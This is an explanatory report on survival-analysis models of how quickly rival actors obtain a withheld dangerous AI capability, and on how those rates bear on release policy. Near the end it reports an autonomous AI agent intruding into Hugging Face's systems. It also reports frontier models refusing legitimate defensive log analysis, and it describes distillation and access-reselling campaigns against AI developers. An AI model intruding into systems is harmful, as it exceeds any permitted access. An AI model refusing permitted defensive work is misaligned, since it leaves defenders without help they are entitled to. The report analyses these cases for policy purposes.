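# Models of how long rivals take to obtain a dangerous AI capability

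## What is being modelled, and what a constant hazard rate assumes

When a developer builds a dangerous AI capability and withholds it, other actors usually keep trying to get it. They can train their own model, steal the first one, train a model to imitate its answers (distillation), or wait for someone else to release something similar. The time they need is called the acquisition time, and models of it estimate the probability that a given rival will have the capability within, for example, six months or five years. A "rival" here is any actor other than the first holder, hostile or not, such as a competing lab, a state, a criminal group or the general public. Much of the argument over withholding AI models depends on these probabilities, since a three-week delay requires very different plans from a three-year one. The mathematics predates AI and comes from survival analysis, the branch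 of statistics that demographers use to study human lifetimes and engineers use to study the lifetimes of machines.

The question became pressing in December 2026, when US cybersecurity officials said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency still told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It warned that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock once the AI breakthroughs mature (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). How fast the operators have to move depends on how long anyone else needs to find the same results. Eight days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees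 fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies think some of their unreleased models are too dangerous to release, so more decisions of this kind are probably coming.

Some models represent the time a rival needs as a single number. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) allows a rival 12 months to catch up, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts its follower six months behind the leader, as an illustrative input. A single number is easy to plan around, but it ignores the chance that a rival succeeds within weeks or is still trying years later. The usual alternative is to treat the wait as random and describe its distribution.

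### Actor, task and starting date

A modeller has to specify which rival an acquisition time applies to. A state intelligence service can pay for a theft or finance a large training run, while a lone criminal can do neither and may have to wait for a public release. The same withheld model can therefore take one rival a few months to obtain and another many years.

The modeller also has to choose a task. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines the acquisition time as the first moment an actor can use an adequate substitute for a specified capability and decision horizon. "Adequate" means good enough for the decision at hand, so the substitute can be a very different model. A substitute can also be adequate for one task and useless for another. In the paper's example, a model may replace the withheld one at finding software vulnerabilities but be unable to carry out an intrusion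 by itself or get a patch deployed. Each rival therefore has a separate acquisition time for each task, and a benchmark score that averages over many tasks does not measure any of them.

The starting date is harder to choose than it seems, because a developer's own staff often have a model months before anyone outside does. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, a forum post from November 2026, compared Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September and found an average gap of about five points on a capability index. Measuring from public release leaves out the period of internal access. The end date needs the same care. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026, opened hosted access the same day and published the weights (the model's parameters) eleven days later. Its deployment guidance recommends at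 least 64 AI accelerator chips, and Commey points out that anyone without such hardware can download the model but is still far from being able to use it. Commey proposes recording four dates for every model: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and actual deployment by the actor in question.

### Survival, hazard and the exponential distribution

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the acquisition time T is greater than t, meaning that the rival still lacks the capability at time t. It starts at 1 and never increases. The name comes from mortality tables, where "surviving" means staying alive.

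The hazard rate λ(t) is the chance per unit of time that the rival acquires the capability now, given that it has not done so yet. If f(t) is the probability density of T, then λ(t) = f(t)/S(t). Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a set of Princeton course notes, shows that the hazard and the survival function carry the same information. Because −f is the derivative of S, the hazard equals −d/dt ln S(t). Integrating from S(0) = 1 gives

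S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx).

Now suppose that the hazard has the same value λ at every moment. The integral is then λt, and

S(t) = e^(−λt).

This is the exponential distribution. Its mean is the area under the survival curve, 1/λ. Its median is the time at which e^(−λt) equals one half, which is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. The distribution is popular largely because one parameter, λ, determines the whole curve.

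The exponential distribution is also memoryless: the time still to wait does not depend on the time already waited. The proof takes two lines.

P(T > s + t, given T > s) = S(s + t)/S(s)

= e^(−λ(s + t))/e^(−λs) = e^(−λt) = P(T > t).

Memorylessness also implies an exponential distribution. Random's *The Exponential Distribution*, a page of an online probability textbook, starts from memorylessness alone, which amounts to S(s + t) = S(s)S(t). This gives S(2) = S(1)², S(1/2) = √S(1), and so on for every fraction, and continuity fills in the remaining times. Only exponential curves satisfy these conditions, with λ = −ln S(1). A modeller who uses an exponential waiting time therefore assumes memorylessness, and has reason to choose another distribution if that assumption is hard to believe about a particular rival.

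Commey's release model uses a hazard rate of λ = 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries. The mean wait is then 1/0.95, or 1.05 years, and the median is 0.73 years, just under nine months. The mean is higher because a minority of waits are very long; about 37% are longer than the mean. The chance of success within a year is 1 − e^(−0.95), or 61%, rather than 95%, because a hazard rate is not a probability and can be greater than 1. There is a 15% chance that the rival still lacks the capability after two years. If so, its expected remaining wait is still 1.05 years, the same as on the first day.

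Memorylessness also makes the starting date matter less. As long as the rival does not yet have the capability, an analyst can start the model on any later day and get the same forecast of the remaining wait. The exponential distribution is the only continuous distribution with this property.

The discrete version of this model is the geometric distribution. If a rival makes one attempt each month and succeeds with the same probability p every time, the chance that it still lacks the capability after n months is (1 − p)ⁿ. Past failures don't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. A hazard rate of 0.95 per year corresponds to a monthly p of about 7.6%.

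### What a constant hazard leaves out

The exponential model has a constant hazard rate, so it assumes that nothing a rival has done so far improves its chances of success. This is a strange assumption for a research programme. A lab that has spent eighteen months gathering data, hiring staff and fixing its training code should be closer to success than it was in its first week, and its hazard rate should have risen.

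The model also has no minimum build time. The exponential density is highest at time zero, so the most likely moment for success is the first one. With λ = 0.95, a rival has a 1.8% chance of obtaining the capability within a week and a 7.6% chance within a month. Those numbers may be about right for a thief with a contact inside the company, but they are absurdly high for a rival that must first order chips and then train a model for several months.

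The capability also gets easier to obtain each year as hardware gets cheaper, researchers publish their methods, and better open models give everyone a more advanced starting point. The hazard rate should therefore rise over time, even for a rival who makes no special effort. A modeller can account for this by raising λ by hand from time to time, but then the hazard rate is no longer constant.

Rivals also learn from failure, though it is less clear whether this raises or lowers the hazard rate. A failed training run can rule out a bad method and make the next attempt more likely to work. A long string of failures can also persuade funders to give up, in which case the hazard rate falls to zero.

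Some rivals never obtain the capability, but a constant hazard rate implies that they all eventually do, because e^(−λt) goes to zero for any positive λ. Rodríguez discusses the same difficulty with marriage. Some people never marry, so the mean age at marriage for the whole population is undefined, although the hazard and the survival function still make sense, and so does the median if at least half the population marries. Suppose that 30% of rivals will never succeed and the rest face a hazard of 0.95 per year. Then S(t) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−0.95t), which levels off at 0.3. The median wait is 1.3 years and the mean is infinite. One could instead restrict the analysis to rivals that eventually succeed, but an observer usually sees only that a rival has not succeeded so far, which statisticians call a censored observation. The observer can't tell from this whether the rival is slow or will never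 succeed.

NIST's *Exponential*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the arrival of cosmic-ray particles and the ticks of a Geiger counter as natural cases of a constant hazard rate. In both, the event comes from outside and nothing builds up beforehand. Some ways of acquiring an AI capability look similar, such as when an employee leaks a file, an administrator leaves a server open, or a competitor publishes its weights. Independent development looks much less like this. Rodríguez gives the exponential distribution a central role in the theory but calls it "probably too simple to be useful in applications in its own right". Commey acknowledges the same trade-off between simplicity and realism, and describes the exponential form as a tractable benchmark.

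The simplest fix is to use different constant rates for different periods. NIST notes that any hazard curve can be approximated by a series of constant rates, each covering a week or a month. A modeller who thinks a rival needs at least six months can set the hazard to zero for that time and to 0.95 per year afterwards. This adds only one number to the model, and the mean wait becomes 1.55 years.

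### Several routes and several steps

A rival seldom depends on a single route. Commey's rate for each actor sums up independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by foreign labs or competitors. Call each such route a channel. Since the rival needs only one of them to work, its acquisition time is the shortest of the channel times. If the channels are independent and each has an exponential wait, the chance that none has worked by time t is

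e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × … = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t).

The shortest wait is also exponential, and its rate is the sum of the channel rates. The chance that a particular channel comes first is its rate divided by that sum. Random's page derives this from the same assumptions.

In an invented example, theft has a rate of 0.20 a year, distillation 0.30 and independent development 0.45. The total is 0.95, and theft comes first 21% of the time. If the developer makes theft impossible, the total falls to 0.75 and the mean wait rises from 1.05 years to 1.33. The increase is a little over three months because the other two channels are still open. Preventing theft would add much more time if theft made up most of the total.

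The sum is only right if the channels are independent. The same condition applies across rivals, where it is harder to believe. A single publication of model weights can give hundreds of actors the capability on the same day. Commey states that the exponential model rules out such common shocks. A modeller who treats these actors as independent will expect them to get the capability one by one, when most of them might get it at once.

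Within a channel, steps usually have to happen in order. A thief must break in, copy a very large file unnoticed, and then find hardware that can run it. Even if the time each step takes is exponentially distributed, the total time is not. Its hazard rate is zero at the start, because the last step can't be finished before the first, and rises as the early steps become more likely to have been completed.

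Other requirements can be met in parallel. A lab building its own model needs both chips and data before it can start training, so the wait is as long as the slower of the two. If the two waits are independent and exponential with rate λ, the probability of being ready by time t is (1 − e^(−λt))². Here again the hazard begins at zero and rises towards λ. According to Random's page, the longest of n such waits has the same distribution as a sum of n independent exponential waits with rates λ, 2λ and so on up to nλ. Parallel prerequisites therefore behave like a series of steps, the last of which takes the longest on average. Three prerequisites that each take a year on average will together take an average of 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 1.83 years.

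A modeller can thus accept a constant hazard for every single step and still have to reject it for the route as a whole.

### Erlang, Weibull and mixture distributions

The Erlang distribution describes the wait for k exponential steps with equal rates, done one after another:

S(t) = e^(−λt) [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

With one step (k = 1), the Erlang distribution is the exponential. With more steps, the hazard starts at zero and rises, and the waits vary less relative to their mean, k/λ. If k grows while the mean stays the same, the distribution approaches a fixed lag, like the 12 months in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, so the exponential model and the single-number models are opposite ends of the same family.

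The Weibull distribution lets the hazard rise or fall according to one shape parameter c, with b setting the time scale:

S(t) = e^(−(t/b)^c).

The hazard rises if c is above 1, falls if c is below 1, and stays constant if c equals 1. The Weibull assumes no particular sequence of steps, so it suits cases where falling costs or accumulated progress plainly matter but nobody can list the stages. Commey suggests it as an extension of the release model.

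A mixture averages over several possible hazard rates, each with a weight p:

S(t) = p₁e^(−λ₁t) + p₂e^(−λ₂t) + … .

The hazard rate of the mixture falls over time even though each component's is constant, because the fast rivals succeed early and the slow ones remain. The standard example is the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets, whose pooled failure times seemed to show a failure rate that fell with age. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, Proschan (2000) found that each plane's failure times followed an exponential distribution, with a different rate for each plane.

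*Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2017), a set of demography course notes, gives a formula for the falling hazard when the rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities). The hazard is λ/(1 + σ²λt), where λ is now the average rate at the start and σ² measures how much the rates differ. The hazard drops faster when the rivals differ more.

Vaupel and Yashin warn in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that taking such group patterns at face value can lead to bad policy if the policy depends on how individuals respond. Suppose that acquisitions slow down two years after a developer withheld something. An official might conclude that the restriction is becoming more effective, when acquisitions have slowed only because the quicker rivals already have the capability. The hazard for each remaining rival may be unchanged.

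Mixtures also apply to a single rival whose rate is unknown. Suppose an analyst thinks the rival's rate is equally likely to be 2 a year or 0.5 a year. At the start, the expected wait is 1.25 years. If two years pass without success, the analyst should assign 95% probability to the slower rate, and the expected remaining wait rises to 1.9 years. The rival's process is memoryless at either rate, but the forecast still depends on how much time has passed, because each month without success is evidence about the rate. This seems to be the most common situation in practice, since hardly anyone who assigns a λ to a foreign intelligence service can claim to know it.

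According to *Unobserved Heterogeneity*, pooled data on a group cannot distinguish a mixture of constant hazards from hazards that fall for each member. A flat group hazard can arise even when every member's hazard rises exponentially, if the members differ by the right amount. So even a record of past acquisitions that fits the exponential curve very well would not show whether any individual rival faces a constant hazard.

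### The standard-deviation check

An analyst with a list of past waits can catch many bad fits by dividing the standard deviation of the waits by their mean. If the waits are exponential, the ratio should be near 1, because an exponential distribution's mean and standard deviation are both 1/λ. For an Erlang distribution with k steps, the ratio is 1/√k, which is 0.5 for four steps. For a Weibull distribution, it is below 1 when the hazard rises and above 1 when the hazard falls. The ratio is always above 1 for a mixture of different exponentials, and it is zero for a fixed lag.

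Suppose five rivals took 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 months to match some capability. The standard deviation is 1.1 months, which is 0.18 times the mean of 6.4 months. An exponential process would hardly ever produce waits so close together. An Erlang distribution would need about thirty steps to produce them, which suggests that something like a shared production schedule or a common shock determines the timing.

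A ratio far from 1 is evidence against the exponential if there are enough cases, but a ratio close to 1 does not establish it, because a mixture of multi-step processes can produce the same result by chance. The ratio is also noisy in small samples, but censored observations are the biggest problem. If a sixth rival has been trying for 20 months without success, an analyst who drops that case because it has no acquisition date gets the 0.18 above. Counting it as a wait of exactly 20 months raises the ratio to 0.65, which is still too low because the rival's true wait is longer than 20 months and may never end.

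## Whom withholding a model delays: a 2026 model

Nobody has usable data on how long the rivals that most worry AI developers, such as foreign intelligence services, have taken to obtain past capabilities. Commey's release model therefore assumes a set of acquisition rates and calculates their consequences. Commey argues that withholding a model delays everyone who has no other route to the capability, and that many defenders, such as hospital IT departments, have fewer routes than a well-funded attacker, such as a state that can try to steal the model's weights. This is an objection to the usual case for withholding, which is that it slows attackers down and gives defenders time to prepare.

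Commey divides the outside world into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries (S), such as states, organised criminal groups and rich competitors, can pursue a substitute even while the developer restricts the model. Distributed defenders (D) are the many software maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems. Opportunistic adversaries (O) attack mainly when the tools are cheap and easy to get. Under restriction, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. Commey assumes that the times sophisticated adversaries and defenders then take to get an adequate substitute, T_S and T_D, are independent and exponentially distributed, with rates λ_S and λ_D. The illustrative rates are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70 a year, which give mean waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

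### The channels behind each rate

Each group's rate is a sum over the channels open to it, such as theft, distillation and access bought through intermediaries. Reporting from 2026 describes several of these channels in use, and some are far more open to one actor than to another.

Theft is the clearest case of a rate that differs between rivals. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies sit at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale for the protection of model weights devised by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. A lab at level 3 can keep out criminal groups without state backing, but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. The theft rate at the same company is therefore low for a criminal gang and possibly quite high for a state.

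There is more evidence of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including those three, of similar campaigns since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Distillation can also use far less data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university team that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

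It is much less clear how far distillation shortens the wait. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters also reported that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities and doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. It may give a rival an adequate substitute for a narrow task long before it gives one for a broad task, if it ever does.

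Other buyers pay a middleman. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not allow in China. Resellers like these take payment in yuan and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

Distillation and resold access both depend on the developer offering the model to customers. Commey's restricted policy, "controlled hosted or gated access", leaves these two channels open, but keeping the model entirely internal closes them. If, to invent a figure, they account for 0.30 of the adversaries' rate λ_S of 0.95, keeping the model internal would cut that rate to 0.65, below the defenders' 0.70. The defenders' rate might fall too, since they can also buy access or distil. Still, an analyst shouldn't apply a rate for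 a restricted commercial product to a model nobody outside the company can use.

### How long each side holds the capability

Commey compares the two groups by calculating how much time each spends with the capability, giving later time less weight. A moment of access at time t has weight e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. Commey sets ρ at 0.35 a year, so a day of access one year from now counts for about 70% of a day now, and a day five years from now counts for about 17%.

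An actor that acquires the capability at time T and keeps it for good has a discounted access time of

∫_T^∞ e^(−ρt) dt = e^(−ρT)/ρ.

Since T is random, the next step is to average e^(−ρT) over the exponential distribution:

∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) λe^(−λt) dt = λ/(λ + ρ).

Dividing by ρ gives the expected discounted access,

A = λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)].

At the illustrative values, A is 2.09 discounted years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders. The difference has a simple form:

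A_S − A_D = (λ_S − λ_D)/[(λ_S + ρ)(λ_D + ρ)].

The denominator is always positive, so restriction gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. The discount rate affects the size of this advantage but not which side has it. Commey calls this result "access inversion" because a policy meant to hold adversaries back gives them the capability for longer than defenders have it.

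The average advantage here is small, at 0.18 discounted years, or a little over two months. The adversary gets its substitute first with probability λ_S/(λ_S + λ_D) = 0.95/1.65, or 58%. In the other 42% of cases the defenders are first, even though λ_S > λ_D.

Under immediate release, an actor has the capability from the first day, for a total of 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Restriction reduces this total by 0.77 discounted years for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. At these rates, then, withholding delays both groups, and delays defenders somewhat more. Commey states that access inversion does not make release the better policy.

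The total of 2.86 discounted years can also be split by who has the capability at each moment. Under restriction, both groups have it for 1.64 years, neither for 0.50, only the adversaries for 0.45, and only the defenders for 0.27. If most of the damage happens while only the adversaries have the capability, the 0.45 matters more than the two totals.

### Why adversaries might be faster

Commey gives a short economic account of where the rates come from. Each actor chooses an effort e, and its rate is

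λ(e) = λ̄ + ke.

Here λ̄ is the rate the actor faces if it does nothing, for instance because someone else might publish a similar model, and k is the amount that each unit of effort adds. The actor values a discounted year of access at v and pays ce²/2 for its effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Its payoff is

vλ(e)/[ρ(λ(e) + ρ)] − ce²/2.

More effort brings diminishing returns and rising costs, so there is exactly one best level, e*. At that level the cost of slightly more effort equals the value of the extra access it buys:

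ce* = vk/(λ̄ + ke* + ρ)².

An actor's rate is higher if it values access more, if its effort is more productive, or if effort is less burdensome for it. All three probably favour a state over a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

Returns diminish steeply, so a large difference in motivation produces only a modest difference in speed. For example, if both groups have a background rate of 0.5 a year, and k and c both equal 1, adversaries who choose a rate of 0.95 must value access about 3.4 times as much as defenders who choose 0.70.

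On this account, the delay also depends on what the developer is withholding. A more dangerous capability is worth more to an attacker, who will put more effort into obtaining it, which shortens the delay if nothing else changes. But the capability may well also be more advanced and so harder to build, which would lengthen the delay. A developer that measured how quickly rivals copied a harmless model could therefore overestimate or underestimate how quickly they would copy a dangerous one.

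Because the hazard is constant, an actor's past effort doesn't improve its later chances. The actors also don't compete for chips or staff, form alliances or learn from one another's successes, so Commey can solve for each actor's effort separately.

### What release adds by a given date

Officials often have a particular date in mind, such as the end of a migration to new encryption. For them the relevant quantity is how much more capability each group would have on that date if the developer released the model now. An actor that would have found a substitute by then anyway gains nothing. An actor that would still be waiting gains the model's full usefulness to it, which Commey writes as q. The probability of still waiting is the survival function, so the expected gain at date t is

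ΔC = qe^(−λt).

If the model is equally useful to both groups, the group with the lower rate always gains more. With q = 1 and the illustrative rates, release adds 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'. The gap peaks at about 0.11 after 15 months and then shrinks, because by then most actors on both sides would have a substitute even without the release. An adversary that already has a substitute gains nothing from release at any date.

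If usefulness differs, the order can depend on the date. The two gains are equal at

t = ln(q_S/q_D)/(λ_S − λ_D).

Commey's illustrative table has q_S = 1.10 and q_D = 0.95, which puts the crossing at about seven months. This leaves out the extra protection that the full model includes when many defenders take part. Release helps adversaries more before the crossing and defenders more afterwards. Two officials who agree on every rate could therefore disagree about who gains from release because one is planning for the next six months and the other for the next two years.

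Commey works through two cases in which release adds more to the adversary than to the defender. In one, defenders are already faster, with λ_D = 1.5 and λ_S = 0.2, and the model is equally useful to both. After a year, release adds 0.82 to the adversary, 3.7 times the 0.22 it adds to the defender. This could describe a capability that large security companies can build themselves but most attackers can't.

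In the other case the adversary finds a substitute much faster, with λ_S = 2 against λ_D = 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to it. After one year, release adds 5e^(−2), or 0.68, to the adversary and e^(−0.5), or 0.61, to the defender. The adversary gains more only until about 13 months, and by the end of the second year release adds 0.09 to the adversary and 0.37 to the defender. Commey's example is correct for the date it uses, but an adversary this fast usually finds a substitute soon, however useful the model is to it.

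These gains also depend on the assumption that anyone can use a released model immediately. Commey's extension adds a fixed delay between release and use, during which an actor can still find another substitute. After six months, an actor with a nine-month delay has gained nothing from the release. If a model needs dozens of specialised chips, small defenders may face such a delay and a state hardly any.

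### Attackers who have no substitute

Opportunistic attackers have neither the money for a training run nor the skills to steal a model, so Commey suggests that their rate λ_O may be close to zero. Then e^(−λ_O t) stays close to 1, and release gives them almost all of q_O at any date t. Even if λ_O is 0.05, a mean wait of 20 years, release adds 90% of q_O after two years.

Withholding a model is therefore most effective against the least capable attackers. Even if the Chinese government would have the same capability within a year anyway, withholding the model can still hinder the thousands of people who would use it for fraud or extortion if they could download it. Whether keeping it from them justifies the burden on defenders depends on how much harm they do, which is a question for the ranking of policies.

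But a rate near zero is hard to defend if other developers keep publishing comparable models, because an opportunistic attacker can use published weights without stealing or building anything. Commey notes that DeepSeek's publication of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 made a substitute more likely for several groups, and that it may also have increased the number of people able to use such a model. The opportunistic attackers' λ_O is then at least the rate at which someone publishes a comparable model they can run, which can be well above zero.

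### A head start for selected defenders

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. Commey calls the interval between the two a defender-first window of length τ. The defenders still have to find the flaws, write and test the patches, and install them. Commey models the time this takes, T_P, as exponentially distributed with rate μ. The head start works if the defenders finish before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release.

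To find the probability, take the density of finishing at time t, μe^(−μt), multiply it by the chance that the adversary still has no substitute, e^(−λ_S t), and add up over the window:

∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λ_S t) dt = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λ_S) is the chance that the defenders beat the adversary if there is no deadline. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the public release. The table compares Commey's baseline rates with a cautionary case from the paper, in which defenders are slow and the adversary is fast.

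| Length of window | μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95 | μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| 2 years | 72% | 11% |
| No public release | 72% | 11% |

At the baseline rates, a one-year window works about 70% of the time, and a second year adds only two percentage points. Most failures happen because the adversary obtains the capability first. With slow defenders and a fast adversary, a one-year window works only 11% of the time, and no longer window can raise that above 11.1%. Doubling the defenders' rate, μ, to 1 would raise the one-year figure to 20%. A developer in that position would do better to pay for patching than to postpone the release.

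Commey also proves that the best window shrinks to zero as λ_S grows, provided the head start is the window's only benefit and every delay does some harm. The formula describes one representative deployment and leaves out patches that don't work, recipients who install at different speeds, and recipients who leak the model. It also leaves out defenders outside the programme who find their own substitutes during the window, so it understates the window's value when many defenders can do this.

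*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same policy in more detail, as a contest over software flaws in weekly rounds, where each attempt at a step succeeds with a fixed probability. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users still have to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a shipped patch. No data exist for most of the probabilities, so the team had five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimate them from benchmark results.

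For a single flaw, their estimates imply that a defender using Anthropic's Mythos Preview ships a patch after 71 days on average. An attacker has a working exploit after 50 days with the same model, or 82 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The defender is therefore faster on average only if it gets Mythos Preview before the attacker does. Installing the patch takes a further 63 days, a figure Landolt and colleagues take from industry data. The total is 134 days, or a rate of about 2.7 a year, close to Commey's μ of 2.5. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but neither number comes from observing defenders use such a model.

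When there are two flaws, Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. But they assume the attacker can't get a substitute for the new model during that time. If it could, at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, it would have a 35% chance of getting one within the 24 weeks. The benefit they calculate is therefore probably too high for a state adversary and may be about right for a criminal group that has no way to get a substitute.

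### The assumptions Commey flags

Commey assumes that the developer sticks to its announced policy and that acquisition rates under restriction stay constant. The paper's own evidence makes the second assumption doubtful. Commey describes a public release that raised the rates of several groups at once, and says that US chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes. Commey recommends reopening a release decision when new foreign weights appear or running costs fall.

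The 2026 model also assumes that the two groups' waits are independent, which rules out common shocks. This assumption matters more for some results than for others. Suppose that 0.30 of each group's rate comes from the same event, the publication of comparable weights by another developer. The adversaries are then first 48% of the time instead of 58%, the defenders are first 30% of the time, and both get the capability on the same day in the remaining 22%. The 2.09 and 1.90 discounted years and the gains from release don't change, because each depends only on one group's own waiting time. The head-start formula is more sensitive to a failure of independence, because each additional recipient is another place from which an adversary might steal the AI model.

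Access in the model is all or nothing, which leaves out cases like one in July 2026, when defenders had access to frontier AI models but couldn't use them for a particular task. An autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. According to Commey, they first tried frontier models through commercial services, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, a less advanced open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. Commey says that representing partial or task-specific substitutes would require a model with more than two states.

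Commey calls the numerical values illustrative assumptions and says the available evidence does not determine λ_S or λ_D. The paper lists six unmeasured quantities. Three are the inputs to the formulas above: how long sophisticated actors need to get a substitute by any channel, how long defenders need and at what cost, and how long it takes to turn access into working protection. The others are the harm from attackers whom only a public release would enable, the extra protection that comes from wider participation, and how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work. In the main sensitivity analysis, Commey varies λ_S from 0.3 to 3 times λ_D. That range includes cases where restriction favours the defenders and cases where it favours their adversaries.

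## How acquisition rates affect the ranking of release policies

A developer that knew λ_S and λ_D exactly could predict how soon adversaries and defenders would get a withheld capability. To decide whether to release the model, it would also need to know how much harm the adversaries would do, how much of it the defenders would prevent, and what everyone else would gain from being able to download the model. The second half of Commey's paper assigns values to all of these and uses them to compare four policies.

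The first two are controlled access and a defender-first window followed by public release. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, or with minimal restrictions. The welfare of each policy is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

Here b(t) stands for broad benefits such as privacy, competition and the freedom to adapt a model. H(t) stands for harm, which is the damage from sophisticated adversaries, minus what defenders prevent, plus the harm from misuse by opportunistic attackers. I is a one-time loss, which for open weights reflects that nobody can recall a published model.

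Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, so the safeguards only affect other users. At the baseline values, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. The acquisition rates affect the choice between releasing the model openly and withholding it, but not the choice of whether to include safeguards in an open release, because everyone has the model from the first day either way.

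### The threshold rate

Commey first compares controlled access with immediate release in a linear version of the model, where the harm adversaries do and the harm defenders prevent add up. Let a be the yearly harm from sophisticated adversaries that have the capability. Let g be the net yearly value of everything else that release changes, which is the extra protection and broad benefits minus the extra opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss. A one-time loss of I is equivalent to a loss of ρI every year.

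After a release, adversaries have the capability all the time. Under control they have it for a fraction λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) of the discounted future, so release adds to their harm only during the remaining ρ/(λ_S + ρ). Release is therefore the better policy if

g > aρ/(λ_S + ρ).

Writing θ for 1 − g/a turns this into λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) > θ, and the two policies tie at

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

θ is the share of the harm adversaries cause that the other effects of release do not offset. Commey gives an equivalent definition, using the welfare difference at λ_S = 0. Release becomes the better policy once adversaries would have the capability for more than a fraction θ of the discounted future even without release.

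As an invented example, set a at 1 and suppose that release adds 0.50 a year in protection and 0.30 in broad benefits. It also adds 0.26 in opportunistic misuse and a one-time loss of 0.40, which at ρ = 0.35 costs 0.14 a year. Then g is 0.40, θ is 0.6, and

λ* = 0.35 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.525 a year.

This threshold corresponds to a mean wait of 1.9 years. Commey's illustrative adversary has a rate of 0.95, well above the threshold, so release is the better policy. But if the harm from extra misuse is 0.41 instead of 0.26, θ rises to 0.75 and λ* to 1.05, and control ranks higher against the same adversary. At θ = 0.9, the threshold is 3.15, a mean wait of less than four months. A slight error in estimating misuse can therefore lead an analyst to choose the wrong policy, even with a perfect estimate of the adversary's speed.

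The defenders' rate also affects the threshold. Defenders who would soon find a substitute gain less from release, which lowers g and raises λ*. So adversaries can be faster than defenders and still too slow for release to be the better policy.

A higher discount rate also raises the threshold if θ stays the same, because it gives more weight to the early period, when the adversary probably has no substitute and withholding works best.

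Commey also examines the value of having many independent defenders, who cover different software, languages and countries. If each defender contributes more, the threshold falls, provided that release reaches more effective defenders than control does. This condition holds easily at the baseline, where the measure of reach is 0.87 under safeguarded release and 0.12 under control. The gap is large because Commey assumes that controlled access reaches only 18% as many defenders as open weights do.

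### When no threshold exists

If g is zero or negative, θ is at least 1 and control is better however fast the adversary is. In the example above, this happens once the harm from extra misuse reaches 0.66 a year. If g is at least as large as a, θ is zero or below, and release is better even against an adversary that would otherwise never get the capability. In both cases, the decision doesn't depend on how quickly a foreign state will catch up.

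An adversary that already holds an adequate substitute is the limiting case of one that acquires the capability very quickly. Withholding the model no longer affects the adversary's capability, so *a* drops out of the comparison. Safeguarded release is then better if the extra protection and broad benefits, minus the extra misuse, exceed ρ times the extra irreversible loss. In the example, the net benefit is 0.54 and the weighted loss is 0.14, so safeguarded release is better.

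This result depends on the strong assumption that the adversary has the same capability under both policies. The withheld model may be considerably better than the substitute, in which case release still helps the adversary. A substitute held by one state also does not help another state that has none.

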